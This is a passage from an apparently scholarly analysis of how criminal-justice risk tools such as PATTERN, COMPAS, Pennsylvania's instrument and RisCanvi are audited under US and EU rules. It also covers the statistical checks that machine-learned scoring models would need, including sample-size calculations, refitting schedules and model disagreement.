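Suppose the single incident report in the man's worked score belongs to another prisoner. Removing it would take off 1 point for the number of reports and 1 for how recent the last one was, which would lower his total from 41 to 39 and put him at low risk. He can work this out himself because the score sheet is public, but a defendant scored by a commercial tool with secret weights, as in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, could not do the same calculation.

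The score sheet does not show what the Bureau entered for each item. A prisoner needs those entries to find a mistake, and his case manager may be unable to explain them. He then has to persuade the Bureau to correct its own mistake. Komar and Hamilton both asked for a procedure giving prisoners their scored items and a right to challenge errors. The Council of State Governments Justice Center's guidelines, which the National Institute of Justice reprinted with the 2022 statements, recommend a standard template for explaining results to the person assessed.

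Outsiders can deal with a design fault more easily than a mistake in one prisoner's record, because the fault is the same for everyone. A single advocate can find it by reading the score sheet, and the Attorney General can fix it for the whole prison population with one decision. The Department made the January 2020 changes within six months of publishing the tool. A mistake in one prisoner's record appears in no public table, and correcting it helps nobody else, so advocates have less reason to take it up.

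Nelson noted that judges can still hear claims that the Bureau has broken federal law, violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. A prisoner therefore has a better chance of being heard in court if he challenges a rule that affects thousands of people than if he shows that staff miscounted his own incident reports.

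## Risk tools and laws with different audit rules

COMPAS is a commercial risk tool that courts and prisons in many US states have used. Northpointe, which sold it, treated its weights as a trade secret, while the Department of Justice publishes the weights for PATTERN. No law like the First Step Act required anyone to retest COMPAS every year and publish the results, and journalists carried out its best-known audit.

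### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

*Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. The team used a public records request to get the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then searched county records for new charges over the next two years.

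COMPAS's errors differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants low risk.

Northpointe replied in July 2016 that the journalists had chosen the wrong measure. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, about 63 percent of Black defendants and about 59 percent of white defendants had reoffended, so a rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. The two sides agreed on most of the numbers. Because 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended overall, a tool of this accuracy could not meet both the journalists' standard and Northpointe's.

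Northpointe defended COMPAS with a comparison close to the one the First Step Act requires. On that comparison, COMPAS did better than PATTERN's general tool for men, where the reoffending rates in the higher risk group were 66 percent for Black men and 72 percent for white men. The two tools have similar racial gaps in their false positive rates. The groups tested and the follow-up periods differ, so these figures do not establish that COMPAS is the better tool. But a review limited to the Act's comparison would probably have rejected the charge of racial bias that made COMPAS notorious.

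The journalists had individual scores and outcomes but not the weights, so they could calculate error rates but could not check the formula for mistakes. Outsiders who study PATTERN have the formula but no individual records, so they must rely on the Department's consultants for the error rates.

### *State v. Loomis* and later cases

Two months after the ProPublica article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on Eric Loomis's challenge to COMPAS. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report showed high risk on all three COMPAS scales, and the judge mentioned those ratings when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not contest a secret formula, that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool should not have taken his sex into account.

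The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information behind his score because it came from public records and his own answers. It also approved using sex as a factor because this made the tool more accurate. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It required presentence reports to include written warnings to judges that the weights are secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some researchers had questioned its treatment of minorities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

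The warnings give a judge reasons to doubt the score but no way to check whether those doubts are justified. Wisconsin could have learned more by ordering a validation study.

*How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later challenge to COMPAS. In *People v. Younglove* (2019), the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected the challenge because the defendants had no evidence that their judges had given the scores any weight. Few defendants could produce such evidence, because most judges don't have to disclose how much a score influenced them. A Virginia appeals court had taken a similar approach in 2004, when it held that a trial judge had properly used his discretion but did not examine how much he had relied on a risk assessment.

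In *Flores v. Stanford*, people imprisoned for crimes they had committed as juveniles sued New York parole officials, alleging that COMPAS penalised them for their youth. In 2021 a federal court allowed their expert, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, to inspect the data used to develop the tool, under strict confidentiality rules that limited what she could tell anyone else. Hester and Labrecque got the equivalent data for PATTERN through a contract rather than a lawsuit, and the Department published what they found.

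A federal prisoner can easily show that PATTERN mattered, because the Act ties the use of credits to the risk level. Getting a court to examine the score at all is harder, as James Dempster found in Oregon.

### Pennsylvania's sentencing instrument

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a risk tool for sentencing in 2010, eight years before the First Step Act. The Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission adopted one in 2019, and courts began using it in July 2020. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) followed the tool's development and then asked judges what they did with it.

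The tool estimates whether someone will be convicted of a new crime within three years of release. It gives up to 18 points based on age, sex, prior convictions, the type of current offence and any juvenile record. For example, a defendant under 21 gets 5 points for age, and one over 49 gets none. The total puts the person in a low, typical or high risk category.

The sentencing form shows "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, and "NA" otherwise. The judge does not see the score or the category. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a presentence investigation report, which describes the defendant's background and might identify someone suited to an alternative to prison. For the tool to change a sentence, the judge must notice the words, order a report they would not otherwise have ordered, and learn something from it that changes their decision.

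This roundabout design came from years of opposition. Between 2017 and 2019 the Commission received more than 100 public testimonies, most of them hostile. Critics called the tool racist, and probation officers objected that they would have to write more reports without more staff. An earlier version had shown judges the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's, but the Commission removed both. It also switched from predicting rearrest to predicting reconviction, a change the Department of Justice rejected for PATTERN in 2020. Commission staff said they could not drop the tool, because the law required one.

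### What the Pennsylvania audit left out

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the tool for the Commission in 2019, before courts began using it. They tested its validity, accuracy and fairness, and made several recommendations:

- discard the high risk category because it was not accurate enough
- raise the cut point for high risk
- remove sex from the items
- do not use a separate scale for violent crime, because it produced too many false positives

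The Commission accepted the second and fourth, so the audit stopped a violence scale before it could affect anyone. PATTERN's violent recidivism tool for men remains in use, although only 32 percent of the men it puts in the higher risk group were rearrested for a violent offense.

The auditors also projected how the tool would even out differences between counties in how often judges order reports, assuming that judges would follow every recommendation. According to Pruss, the auditors did not consult the people affected or consider how judges would use their discretion.

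Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, three probation officers, and four current or former Commission staff members. Only two judges regularly looked at the tool's recommendation, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision to order a report. The Commission's data also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool was introduced.

Most of the judges did not find the tool useful. They already had habits about when to order a report, and nearly half thought the reports were unhelpful, often because they could get the same information by talking to the defendant. Several did not know where the recommendation appeared on the form. One refused to believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. The Commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

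Distrust of algorithms was a smaller factor. About half of the judges worried that a score would ignore a defendant's humanity, and some raised racial bias, but most wanted more data at sentencing. Four strongly supported risk assessment, and some of them preferred a more detailed tool their counties already used. Several judges also worried that following the recommendation to order a report could keep a low-risk defendant with a short sentence in jail longer, because a report can take 60 days or more.

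The sample is small, and only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part. Those who agreed were probably more interested in risk tools than their colleagues, so the interviews may understate how widely judges ignored this tool. The paper discloses that Pruss has campaigned against such technology, but the Commission's figures independently support the main finding.

An audit of predictions would have given the same results whether every judge used the tool or none did. To find out whether the tool had any effect, auditors needed records of judges' decisions, such as how often they ordered reports for low-risk defendants before and after July 2020.

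Records of decisions can also show whether judges use a tool unequally. Pruss cites research on a pretrial tool in Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and the racial gap in releases grew. Nguyen and colleagues cite research from Virginia, where judges who used a risk tool gave Black defendants sentences 15 to 20 percent longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk level. Correcting the scores would not have removed that difference, because it arose among people with equal scores.

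PATTERN leaves officials less discretion, since the Act itself sets the consequences of a low rating. Wardens still use discretion when they decide petitions, as do staff when they recommend programmes or arrange transfers. A test like the one in Virginia would compare how often wardens approve petitions from Black and white prisoners with similar scores. But so few prisoners petition that the test could detect only a very large difference.

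Pruss concludes that risk tools should be abolished because they cost a lot and have not been shown to help. Pennsylvania is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because its tool had been reduced to two words on a form. It is better evidence that a legislature can satisfy its own mandate without changing any defendant's sentence. The First Step Act at least requires the Bureau of Prisons to act on the score.

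### What the Constitution and state laws require

American courts could in principle provide the checks that a statute lacks. Nguyen and colleagues searched the Constitution, court decisions, statutes and regulations for computer scientists' definitions of fairness. They connect due process with the choice of items in a tool, and equal protection with how the tool's results affect groups and individuals.

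The First Step Act requires the Attorney General to reduce unwarranted disparities whether or not anyone intended them, a duty that the Constitution's equal protection guarantee does not impose. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a law is not unconstitutional merely because it affects one race more than another. A constitutional challenge based only on PATTERN's racial gaps would therefore probably fail.

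State laws differ on which items a risk tool may use. All the sources that Nguyen and colleagues examined leave out race, but they vary on sex and age, both of which PATTERN uses. *Loomis* approved the use of sex, while New Jersey forbids pretrial release recommendations that discriminate by gender. Pennsylvania's regulations allow both sex and age, and some rules in Illinois and Oregon include neither.

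California has the most detailed fairness rules that Nguyen and colleagues found for pretrial risk tools. Its law requires public information on how each item is scored and weighted, risk levels by race, sex, offence and postcode, and accuracy by race, sex and offence. It also requires information on any unequal effects by income, which the Department's reviews of PATTERN do not cover. The First Step Act goes further than these reporting duties by requiring the Department to reduce disparities.

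Nguyen and colleagues found no statute or regulation that requires individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar results, though courts have long described equal protection in almost those words. A test for individual fairness would raise questions about PATTERN's cut points. A man with 39 points on the general tool and a man with 40 have almost the same chance of reoffending, but only the second needs a warden's permission to use his credits. Comparisons of racial groups would not detect this problem because it affects people of every race.

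### Federal rules for high-impact AI

Since April 2025, PATTERN has also been subject to a general policy on the government's use of AI, *Memo 25-21* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), known as M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued the memo, which replaced a 2024 memo from the Biden administration and is still in effect. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both memos to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics, which helps explain why many of the safeguards survived the change of president.

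The memo sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Uses presumed to be high-impact include determinations about recidivism, parole and supervised release. The memo covers machine learning, however simple the system. PATTERN qualifies because its weights came from boosted regression and its ratings determine who needs to petition.

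For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before using it, and monitor it afterwards
- assess its likely effects, and have someone in the agency who did not help develop it review that assessment
- train the staff who operate it and provide human oversight
- give people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
- let users and the public comment

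This is a modest form of independence, because the reviewer can be a colleague of the developers. Even so, Hester and Labrecque could not serve as reviewers of version 1.3, because they built it.

The memo also directs agencies to publish the code of AI systems made for them where practicable, with exceptions for privacy, security, contracts and legal restrictions. This could apply to the code that turns prison records into PATTERN items, where the consultants found the most serious errors in 2020. The Department refused to release PATTERN's data that year for a reason that concerned arrest records, which are separate from the code.

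Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its reasons. Limited pilot programmes are exempt.

### PATTERN in the Justice Department's inventory

The Justice Department lists PATTERN in its 2025 inventory of AI uses and labels it high-impact. According to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, the entry describes PATTERN as "agentic" AI in use since July 2025. Agentic AI usually means software that plans and carries out tasks with some independence. But PATTERN adds up points from a fixed sheet, and the Bureau has used it since January 2020. Either the entry is wrong or it describes newer software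 connected with the tool. The Department did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

According to the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* page, the information in the 2024 edition is "as reported by the components", meaning the department's offices, although technical staff and senior officials helped to check it. A reader who relied only on the 2025 entry for PATTERN would be wrong about what kind of system it is and how long it has affected prisoners.

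Whether PATTERN met the April deadline is also unclear. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists the Justice Department among the agencies that had neither posted an updated inventory nor answered questions about compliance. The Department may have done the work without publishing it. PATTERN already has more public test results than most government systems, but the memo also calls for other measures, including a route of appeal and the kind of staff assessment that GAO found missing at the Bureau.

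Agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact AI systems in *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of OMB's consolidated data for 2025 that covers 3,611 systems in all. They left the question blank for 317 of the 445. Many of the high-impact systems were not yet in use, and a blank does not prove that there is no appeal process. But for most of these systems, the public cannot tell from the inventory whether an affected person can appeal.

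The "principal basis" test also lets agencies avoid the high-impact label. They presumed 110 other systems to be high-impact and then decided that they were not, often because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, says in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the wording may serve as a loophole and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. An agency could plausibly argue that a score is not the principal basis for a decision if a judge or warden merely considers it. That would be much harder to argue for PATTERN's lower ratings, which let a prisoner apply his credits without anyone's permission.

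Missing the deadline seems to have had few consequences. FedScoop reported that the Department of Homeland Security posted its update months late and withdrew or reclassified some systems at the same time. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that the department had still failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards.

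The memo does not bind the states, which run most American prisons. Michigan planned to begin testing a new system for setting prisoners' security levels on 1 December 2026, with technology from the non-profit Recidiviz. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reports that officials expect its predictions of violence to be about 30 percent more accurate but did not explain in their announcement how they calculated this. The figure could refer to the AUC, the number of false positives or something else, so outsiders cannot check it.

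### The European Union's AI Act

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act classifies other systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending as "high-risk" and allows them under certain conditions. Its definition of law enforcement authorities includes those that carry out criminal penalties, so it covers prisons.

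Nguyen and colleagues state that the Act bans recidivism tools and probably rules out race, sex and age as items. This is too broad, because the passage they quote limits the ban with the word "solely". If the Act banned every such tool, there would have been no reason to put tools that assess reoffending on its high-risk list.

It is harder to say how much an assessment must contain besides profiling. A prison service could argue that its tool relies on convictions and recorded misconduct, which are verifiable, and that an official makes the final decision. A critic could reply that combining those facts into a score is still profiling. The critic would have a stronger case where the score takes effect automatically. Under the First Step Act, for example, a prisoner whose rating stays low earns credit at the faster rate without any official reassessing his risk.

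The high-risk rules require the provider, usually the developer, to manage risks throughout the system's life, look for and reduce bias in its data, test its accuracy, and keep technical records. A public authority must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses the system. For crime-risk tools, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the tool. The provider must register the tool in an EU database, but the entries for law enforcement are not public. A regulator can demand the records and order a system that breaks the rules off the market.

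Someone affected by a decision can complain to the regulator and ask the authority to explain the system's role in it. A prisoner who thought his score was wrong might learn more this way than the Bureau is now required to tell him. He would still depend on national law to overturn the decision.

These high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as crime-risk assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules could apply to prison tools such as Catalonia's RisCanvi from 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

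### The duties side by side

The table compares the five arrangements. The Pennsylvania column describes what the Commission did, and the EU column describes the rules due to apply from December 2027.

| | First Step Act (PATTERN) | Wisconsin after *Loomis* (COMPAS) | Pennsylvania's instrument | US memo M-25-21 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test | Attorney General | Nobody, under the ruling | Commission, with an outside audit | The agency, with an internal reviewer | Provider |
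| How often | Every year | No schedule | Audit in 2019, later analysis of use | Before use, then ongoing | Before use, then ongoing |
| What is published | Tool and yearly review | Warnings, but not the weights | Items and points | Inventory entry and any waivers | Very little for law enforcement |
| Must disparity be reduced? | Yes, as far as possible | No | Left to the Commission | Only unlawful discrimination | Bias in the data must be reduced |
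| Who can stop use | Attorney General can replace the tool, but must keep one | Judges can disregard the score | Legislature | The agency, which must stop if non-compliant | Regulator |
| Can individuals appeal? | Only through the Bureau's general complaint process | Yes, against the sentence | Yes, against the sentence | Yes, "when appropriate" | Complaint and explanation |

Of the five, only the First Step Act combines a fixed yearly test, public results and a duty to reduce disparities between groups. It has weaker rules for stopping a faulty tool and for individual appeals, but M-25-21 appears to fill both gaps for PATTERN.

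The memo may add little in practice. It lets agencies adapt an existing appeal process, so the Bureau could rely on the four-step complaint process that Dempster used. It also requires the Department to stop using a high-impact system that lacks the minimum safeguards, but the Act requires a risk level for every prisoner, and a memo cannot override a statute. If PATTERN failed to comply, the Department would have to replace it quickly, fix it while still using it, or have its chief AI officer sign a waiver. The Department would at least have to publish the waiver and the reasons for it.

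## Applying these checks to machine-learned scoring models

PATTERN's developers fitted it by machine learning, but the Bureau scores prisoners with a short sheet of rounded points. An agency could skip the rounding and score people with the fitted model itself, as Catalonia's prisons and the probation service of England and Wales already do. Both use logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of learned model, and researchers in both places have tested more complex ones. The checks on PATTERN relied on the sheet being short and seldom changing, which would not be true of a large model that an agency refits every year.

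### Publishing the score

The general tool for men has 14 items with 57 possible answers in total. Those answers can combine in about 106 million ways, but because the points are added together, a table of 57 numbers is enough to calculate the score for any combination. A prisoner can therefore work out how one more course would affect his risk level.

Gradient-boosted trees, a common kind of complex model, add up the results of many small decision trees. The effect of one answer can depend on the others. Completing a course might lower a 45-year-old man's score but leave a 22-year-old's unchanged. No short table could describe such a model. The agency could publish the model file, but a prisoner would need software to calculate his score, which he can now do by addition.

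The agency could replace the sheet by giving each prisoner the entries behind his score and the version of the model that produced it. It could then rerun the model on request, with one more programme added or a disputed incident report removed.

The agency could also guarantee that progress in prison never raises a score. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a study of Catalonia's risk tool RisCanvi, Singh and Castillo (2026) built this guarantee into gradient-boosted trees as well as simple scoring rules. An auditor could test it without understanding the model by changing one entry at a time to show progress in the record of each person in custody, then checking whether any score rose.

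### Retraining faster than the results arrive

The August 2024 review of PATTERN was useful partly because the Bureau was still using the version it tested. An agency with a machine-learned model might refit it every year to keep up with changes in crime and policing. The agency would then replace each version before anyone could test it on the people it had scored.

Suppose an agency introduces version A in January 2027, replaces it every January, and measures reoffending over three years.

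| Date | Event | Version in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Version A starts, fitted to people who left prison by the end of 2023 | A |
| 1 January 2028 | Version B replaces it | B |
| 31 December 2028 | One-year outcomes are complete for everyone released in 2027 | B |
| 31 December 2030 | Three-year outcomes are complete for the same people | D |
| Late 2032 | The agency publishes the results, if it takes as long as the National Institute of Justice took for fiscal 2019 | F |

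By the time the public learned how well version A had worked, the agency would be using its fifth successor. The wait would be even longer for results on people version A scored in 2027 who left prison later. RisCanvi counts reoffending over five years, and using that period would add another two years to the wait.

A shorter follow-up period helps a little. Of the people released in fiscal 2019 who reoffended within three years, about 60 percent had done so in the first year. The general tool for men had an AUC of .750 after one year and .775 after three. One-year results could therefore expose a serious failure, but they would not arrive until the last day version B is in use.

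Refitting on recent releases can also overrepresent people who reoffend, as happened in Singh and Castillo's data. They wanted to predict reoffending among people released in 2019. From the 2015 to 2018 releases, they could use only people who had already reoffended, because five years had not yet passed for the others. As a result, about 55 percent of the people in their training data had reoffended, compared with 29 percent of those released in 2019. The false positive rate of their gradient-boosted trees rose from 26 percent on the training data to 47 percent on the 2019 releases, and the mismatch probably explains part of that rise. Leaving out the recent years made the models less accurate, so it was not an easy fix.

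A refit can also change what prisoners are rewarded for. When the National Institute of Justice refitted PATTERN for version 1.3, it dropped the time since a serious incident report from the general tool for men, and both counts of incident reports from the violent tool for women. Singh and Castillo warn that a prisoner's score may not reflect his progress if a new model gives less weight to the things he has worked on. With yearly refits, a man on a five-year sentence could see the scoring rules change four or five times.

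The alternative is to freeze each version for several years and keep a copy after its retirement, so that researchers can test it once the outcomes are in. Freezing has a cost too. PATTERN's weights stayed fixed while the gap between Black and white men with equal scores grew to 6.6 points. An agency could limit that cost with two checks that need no new outcomes:

- It could test the refitting procedure on the past, by fitting a model to older releases and testing it on later ones, then repeating this for several years.
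- It could watch for changes in the people being scored. Between the 2009 to 2013 releases used to fit PATTERN and the fiscal 2019 releases, the share with at least one incident report rose from 26 to 39 percent, and the share under 26 years old fell from 14 to 8 percent.

Changes of that size are a good reason to check the weights before the three years are up, though they do not prove that the weights are wrong.

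### How many people a group comparison needs

The Act's fairness comparison needs only scores, outcomes and group membership, so it works on any model, including one whose workings are secret. Its main weakness is small sample sizes.

Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether two groups with the same rating reoffend at different rates. The usual standard is a test that finds a real gap four times out of five (80 percent power) and raises a false alarm one time in twenty (the 5 percent level). The number of people needed in each group is roughly

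n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the reoffending rate and d is the gap. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For a gap of 5 points near a rate of 45 percent, this gives 7.84 × 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 0.0025, or about 1,550 people in each group.

Many groups are far smaller. The fiscal 2019 releases included 2,112 white women and 96 Asian women. For groups of unequal size, the smallest gap the test can reliably find is

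2.80 × √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

With 96 Asian women, 2,112 white women and the same 45 percent rate, the smallest gap the reviewer could find is about 15 points. Adding more white women would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number of white women, the reviewer would need about 780 Asian women to find a 5-point gap, which is eight years of releases at the 2019 rate.

The National Institute of Justice found a gap of 9.9 points for Asian women on the general tool and reported it as not statistically significant. At the women's actual reoffending rate of 31 percent, a simple comparison of groups this size would miss a real 10-point gap about half the time, so the result is weak evidence that the tool treats Asian women fairly. Comparisons within a single risk level are even weaker evidence because the groups are smaller. For example, the general tool rated only 34 Native American men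 as minimum risk.

Comparisons of false positive rates between groups can be unstable. In the RisCanvi data, the largest difference under Singh and Castillo's ordinary scoring rules was 30 points on the training data, but only 2.5 points on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

Yearly refits would make the shortage worse if reviewers tested each version only on the people it had scored. If the agency keeps the raw records, reviewers can avoid this by using the current model to score people released over several past years. They would have to leave out anyone whose record the agency had used to fit the model. The pooled result would describe people who left prison under older conditions, as the existing PATTERN reviews do.

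A complex model can treat combinations of traits differently, so reviewers also need to check those combinations. For example, a model can be accurate for women and for Native Americans overall, yet wrong for young Native American women. Testing every combination would produce false alarms, so reviewers need to allow for the number of tests. In its December 2021 review, the National Institute of Justice ran 48 tests of differential prediction and found 28 significant results, compared with the two or three expected by chance alone.

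### Re-running the code and rescoring everyone

PATTERN's worst errors in 2020 were in the code that turned prison records into items. Every learned model needs such code, so checking it is just as useful, but it takes more work when there are more inputs. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 1,500 variables from six data sources on 274,811 people in England and Wales. Any of those variables could contain a mistake like counting participation in a course as completing it. The researchers warn of data-entry mistakes and of records that retention rules may have left incomplete. They also tested models with 40 variables, which would be much easier to check.

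Reproducing a model's fitted weights is harder than checking its inputs. Singh and Castillo ran the same program ten times from different random starting points and got different scoring rules. They also stopped each run after four hours, before the program had proved that its answer was the best, so a faster computer might have found a different one. An auditor who refits such a model and gets different weights has not necessarily found an error.

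The agency therefore needs to keep the exact model file, the random starting points, the software versions and the training data. PATTERN's training data grew from 280,588 releases to 283,139 when the Bureau rebuilt the dataset in 2021. The original had counted only one release per person in any fiscal year, and the Bureau had since removed a few people who had entered witness protection. The consultants also found that the developers had meant to exclude people who died within three years but had left them in.

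With a saved model file, an auditor can apply a much stricter test. Running the same file on the same entries should reproduce each person's score, and any mismatch is an error. For an independent rescoring, a second team would write its own code to turn the raw records into entries, run the saved model on everyone in custody, and compare the results with the scores on file. This check is as useful for a complicated model as for a simple one. The consultants and the Bureau did something close to it with PATTERN in November 2020.

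Sometimes the auditor must rescore more than one model. Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* describes two predictors in England and Wales, one for general and one for violent reoffending, that use a third predictor's score as an input. Updating the third could change the other two scores even if those models stayed the same, so the agency would have to freeze and rescore all three together.

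Outsiders can do this work without the records becoming public. Dickson, Short and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending*, report that a fellowship to test OxRec on people released from English prisons began in October 2024 and that data access followed in January 2025. Singh and Castillo obtained their data by asking the Catalan Department of Justice. They could not publish it, but other researchers can also request it. For PATTERN, the US Department of Justice's agreements with the states about arrest records might permit secure access, since the consultants already work with those records.

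### Field audits and public comment

GAO's checks for late assessments, poor records and delayed transfers would work the same way for any model. Staff who could not explain a 15-item sheet would probably have more trouble explaining gradient-boosted trees. Auditors would also need an automatic log of each score, with the model version, the inputs, any staff changes and the decision that followed.

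RisCanvi shows why the log should also cover decisions. Staff can lower its rating if they give reasons, but Singh and Castillo cite reports of prosecutors using the original rating to oppose release after staff had lowered it. An accuracy test would not detect this misuse. Staff are also supposed to reassess everyone every six months, but most prisoners' records have longer gaps.

Public comment depends more on a readable scoring sheet. Anyone reading the Department of Justice's July 2019 report could see that surrendering voluntarily to prison took 12 points off a man's general score, as much as completing more than ten programmes. The Department later removed the item. In a complex model, the effect of voluntary surrender could vary from person to person, and even if the item were removed, other inputs could carry much of the same information.

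The agency could instead publish the list of inputs before adopting a model and invite the public to challenge particular ones. For each challenge, it would refit the model without that input and report how accuracy and the gaps between groups changed. Commenters would have to trust the agency to run these tests honestly, whereas they could read the 2019 sheet themselves.

### How scores change the outcomes used to test them

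When officials act on a score, their decisions can change the behaviour the score was meant to predict. Every test of PATTERN so far has avoided this problem by using data on people released before 2020. If an agency kept refitting a machine-learned model, the altered outcomes would become part of its training data.

Of 100 men rated medium risk, about 59 would normally reoffend. If their priority for programmes helps them and only 45 reoffend, a reviewer would conclude that the tool had overstated their risk, although the rating had helped to lower it. A refitted model would give similar men lower scores, they would lose their priority, and the rate could climb back towards 59%.

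The opposite can happen too. If a medium rating keeps men in prison longer, and the extra months cause them to lose jobs and family ties, 65 of the 100 might reoffend. The rating would then look correct, or even too low, partly because it had led to some of the reoffending.

Arrest records can create another feedback loop, which Singh and Castillo warn can reinforce bias. If police patrol one area more heavily and make more arrests there, the next model gives more weight to traits common in that area, and people with those traits get higher scores.

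RisCanvi avoids part of this loop by counting only people who return to prison to serve a new sentence. This is hard to record because some people return for crimes they committed before their earlier term. Singh and Castillo wrote a program to apply the legal rules, and researchers at the Catalan Department of Justice corrected samples of its output until it matched their labels. They then checked it against existing labels for the 2010 to 2015 releases. The Bureau's reconviction project has a harder task because American conviction records are scattered across many jurisdictions, but the Catalan program shows that the legal rules need not be the obstacle.

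### Designs that can separate prediction from effect

One solution is to introduce a new tool or version in stages. The Bureau, which had 122 institutions in 2019, could draw lots to decide which switch first and which switch a year later, then compare people released from each group during that year. Both groups would go through the same changes in policing, so a difference in reoffending would probably be due to the switch. The Bureau instead began using PATTERN everywhere in January 2020, just before the pandemic, and lost the chance for this comparison. A staggered start would still require years of follow-up, and transfers between prisons would make the results less clear.

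Reviewers can also compare people just above and just below a cut point, such as men with 40 and 39 points on the general tool. Their predicted risk is almost the same, so if they reoffend at clearly different rates, the rating itself is a likely cause.

The federal system may be large enough for this comparison. In fiscal 2019 the medium band on the general tool for men covered 15 points and included 8,582 men, about 570 per point. At that average, the three scores just above the cut point would include about 1,700 men a year. Only 57 percent of the men released that year were eligible for credits, which leaves nearly 1,000. If the three scores just below the cut point included as many eligible men, two years of releases would exceed the 1,550 per group needed to detect a 5-percentage-point difference. A full analysis would need more men because it must also account for how risk rises with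 the score.

Another difficulty is that prisoners can try to get their scores below the cut point. A man with 41 points can take one more course and drop to 38, so the men just below the cut point may be more motivated than those just above it. Reviewers could look for an unusual number of people just below 40, using the 2019 releases as a baseline because those men had no score to improve. They could also study score changes that prisoners can't choose, such as the drop when a man turns 30.

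The same comparison works with a complex model if the agency saves each person's exact score. Refitting the model every year would weaken the comparison, because people near the cutoff could move across it with each refit.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about individuals

Refitting a model changes some people's risk classifications partly because many different models can be about equally accurate. Singh and Castillo measured how often such models disagree about the same person. They believe theirs is the first study of this problem in a recidivism tool that is in use.

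RisCanvi, in use since 2009, places people at low, medium or high risk based on 43 inputs, of which 20 are fixed and 23 can change. Staff consider the result in evaluations that inform decisions about parole, prison conditions and programmes. Singh and Castillo had records of 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, about 17 times as many as the current version was trained on. They fitted their models to earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

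Most of the models were scoring rules with whole-number weights, much like PATTERN's sheet. A program first searched for an accurate rule. It then searched for other rules whose error rate on the training data was within 1 percentage point of the first rule's, and kept those with the smallest differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Ten runs produced 78 rules, and an agency could reasonably have chosen any of them.

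The 78 rules had considerably different weights, but two picked at random gave the same person the same prediction 91 percent of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent of the people released in 2019. Most disagreements were about people close to the line between the two predictions.

Agreement among the 78 rules was 91 percent because they tended to be wrong about the same people. Suppose instead that each rule is wrong about 35 percent of people, roughly the error rate of the simple rules on the 2019 releases, and that the errors are spread as evenly as possible, so that 27 or 28 rules are wrong about each person. If 27 are wrong and 51 are right, 27 × 51 = 1,377 of the 3,003 pairs disagree, and agreement is only about 54 percent.

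With 91 percent agreement, two equally defensible rules would still disagree about roughly 170 of the 1,881 people. If the same rate applied to the 78,973 federal prisoners whom the Bureau counted as eligible for time credits in February 2026, replacing one good model with another would move about 7,100 of them between risk groups, with no change in their conduct. PATTERN's change from version 1.2 to 1.3, which also corrected errors, moved 4.2 percent.

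Actual disagreement may also be greater, because all 78 rules came from one search method and had the same restrictions. Singh and Castillo did not determine whether some other accurate rule would have changed a given person's result. They note that earlier studies, including some on COMPAS data, often found substantial disagreement.

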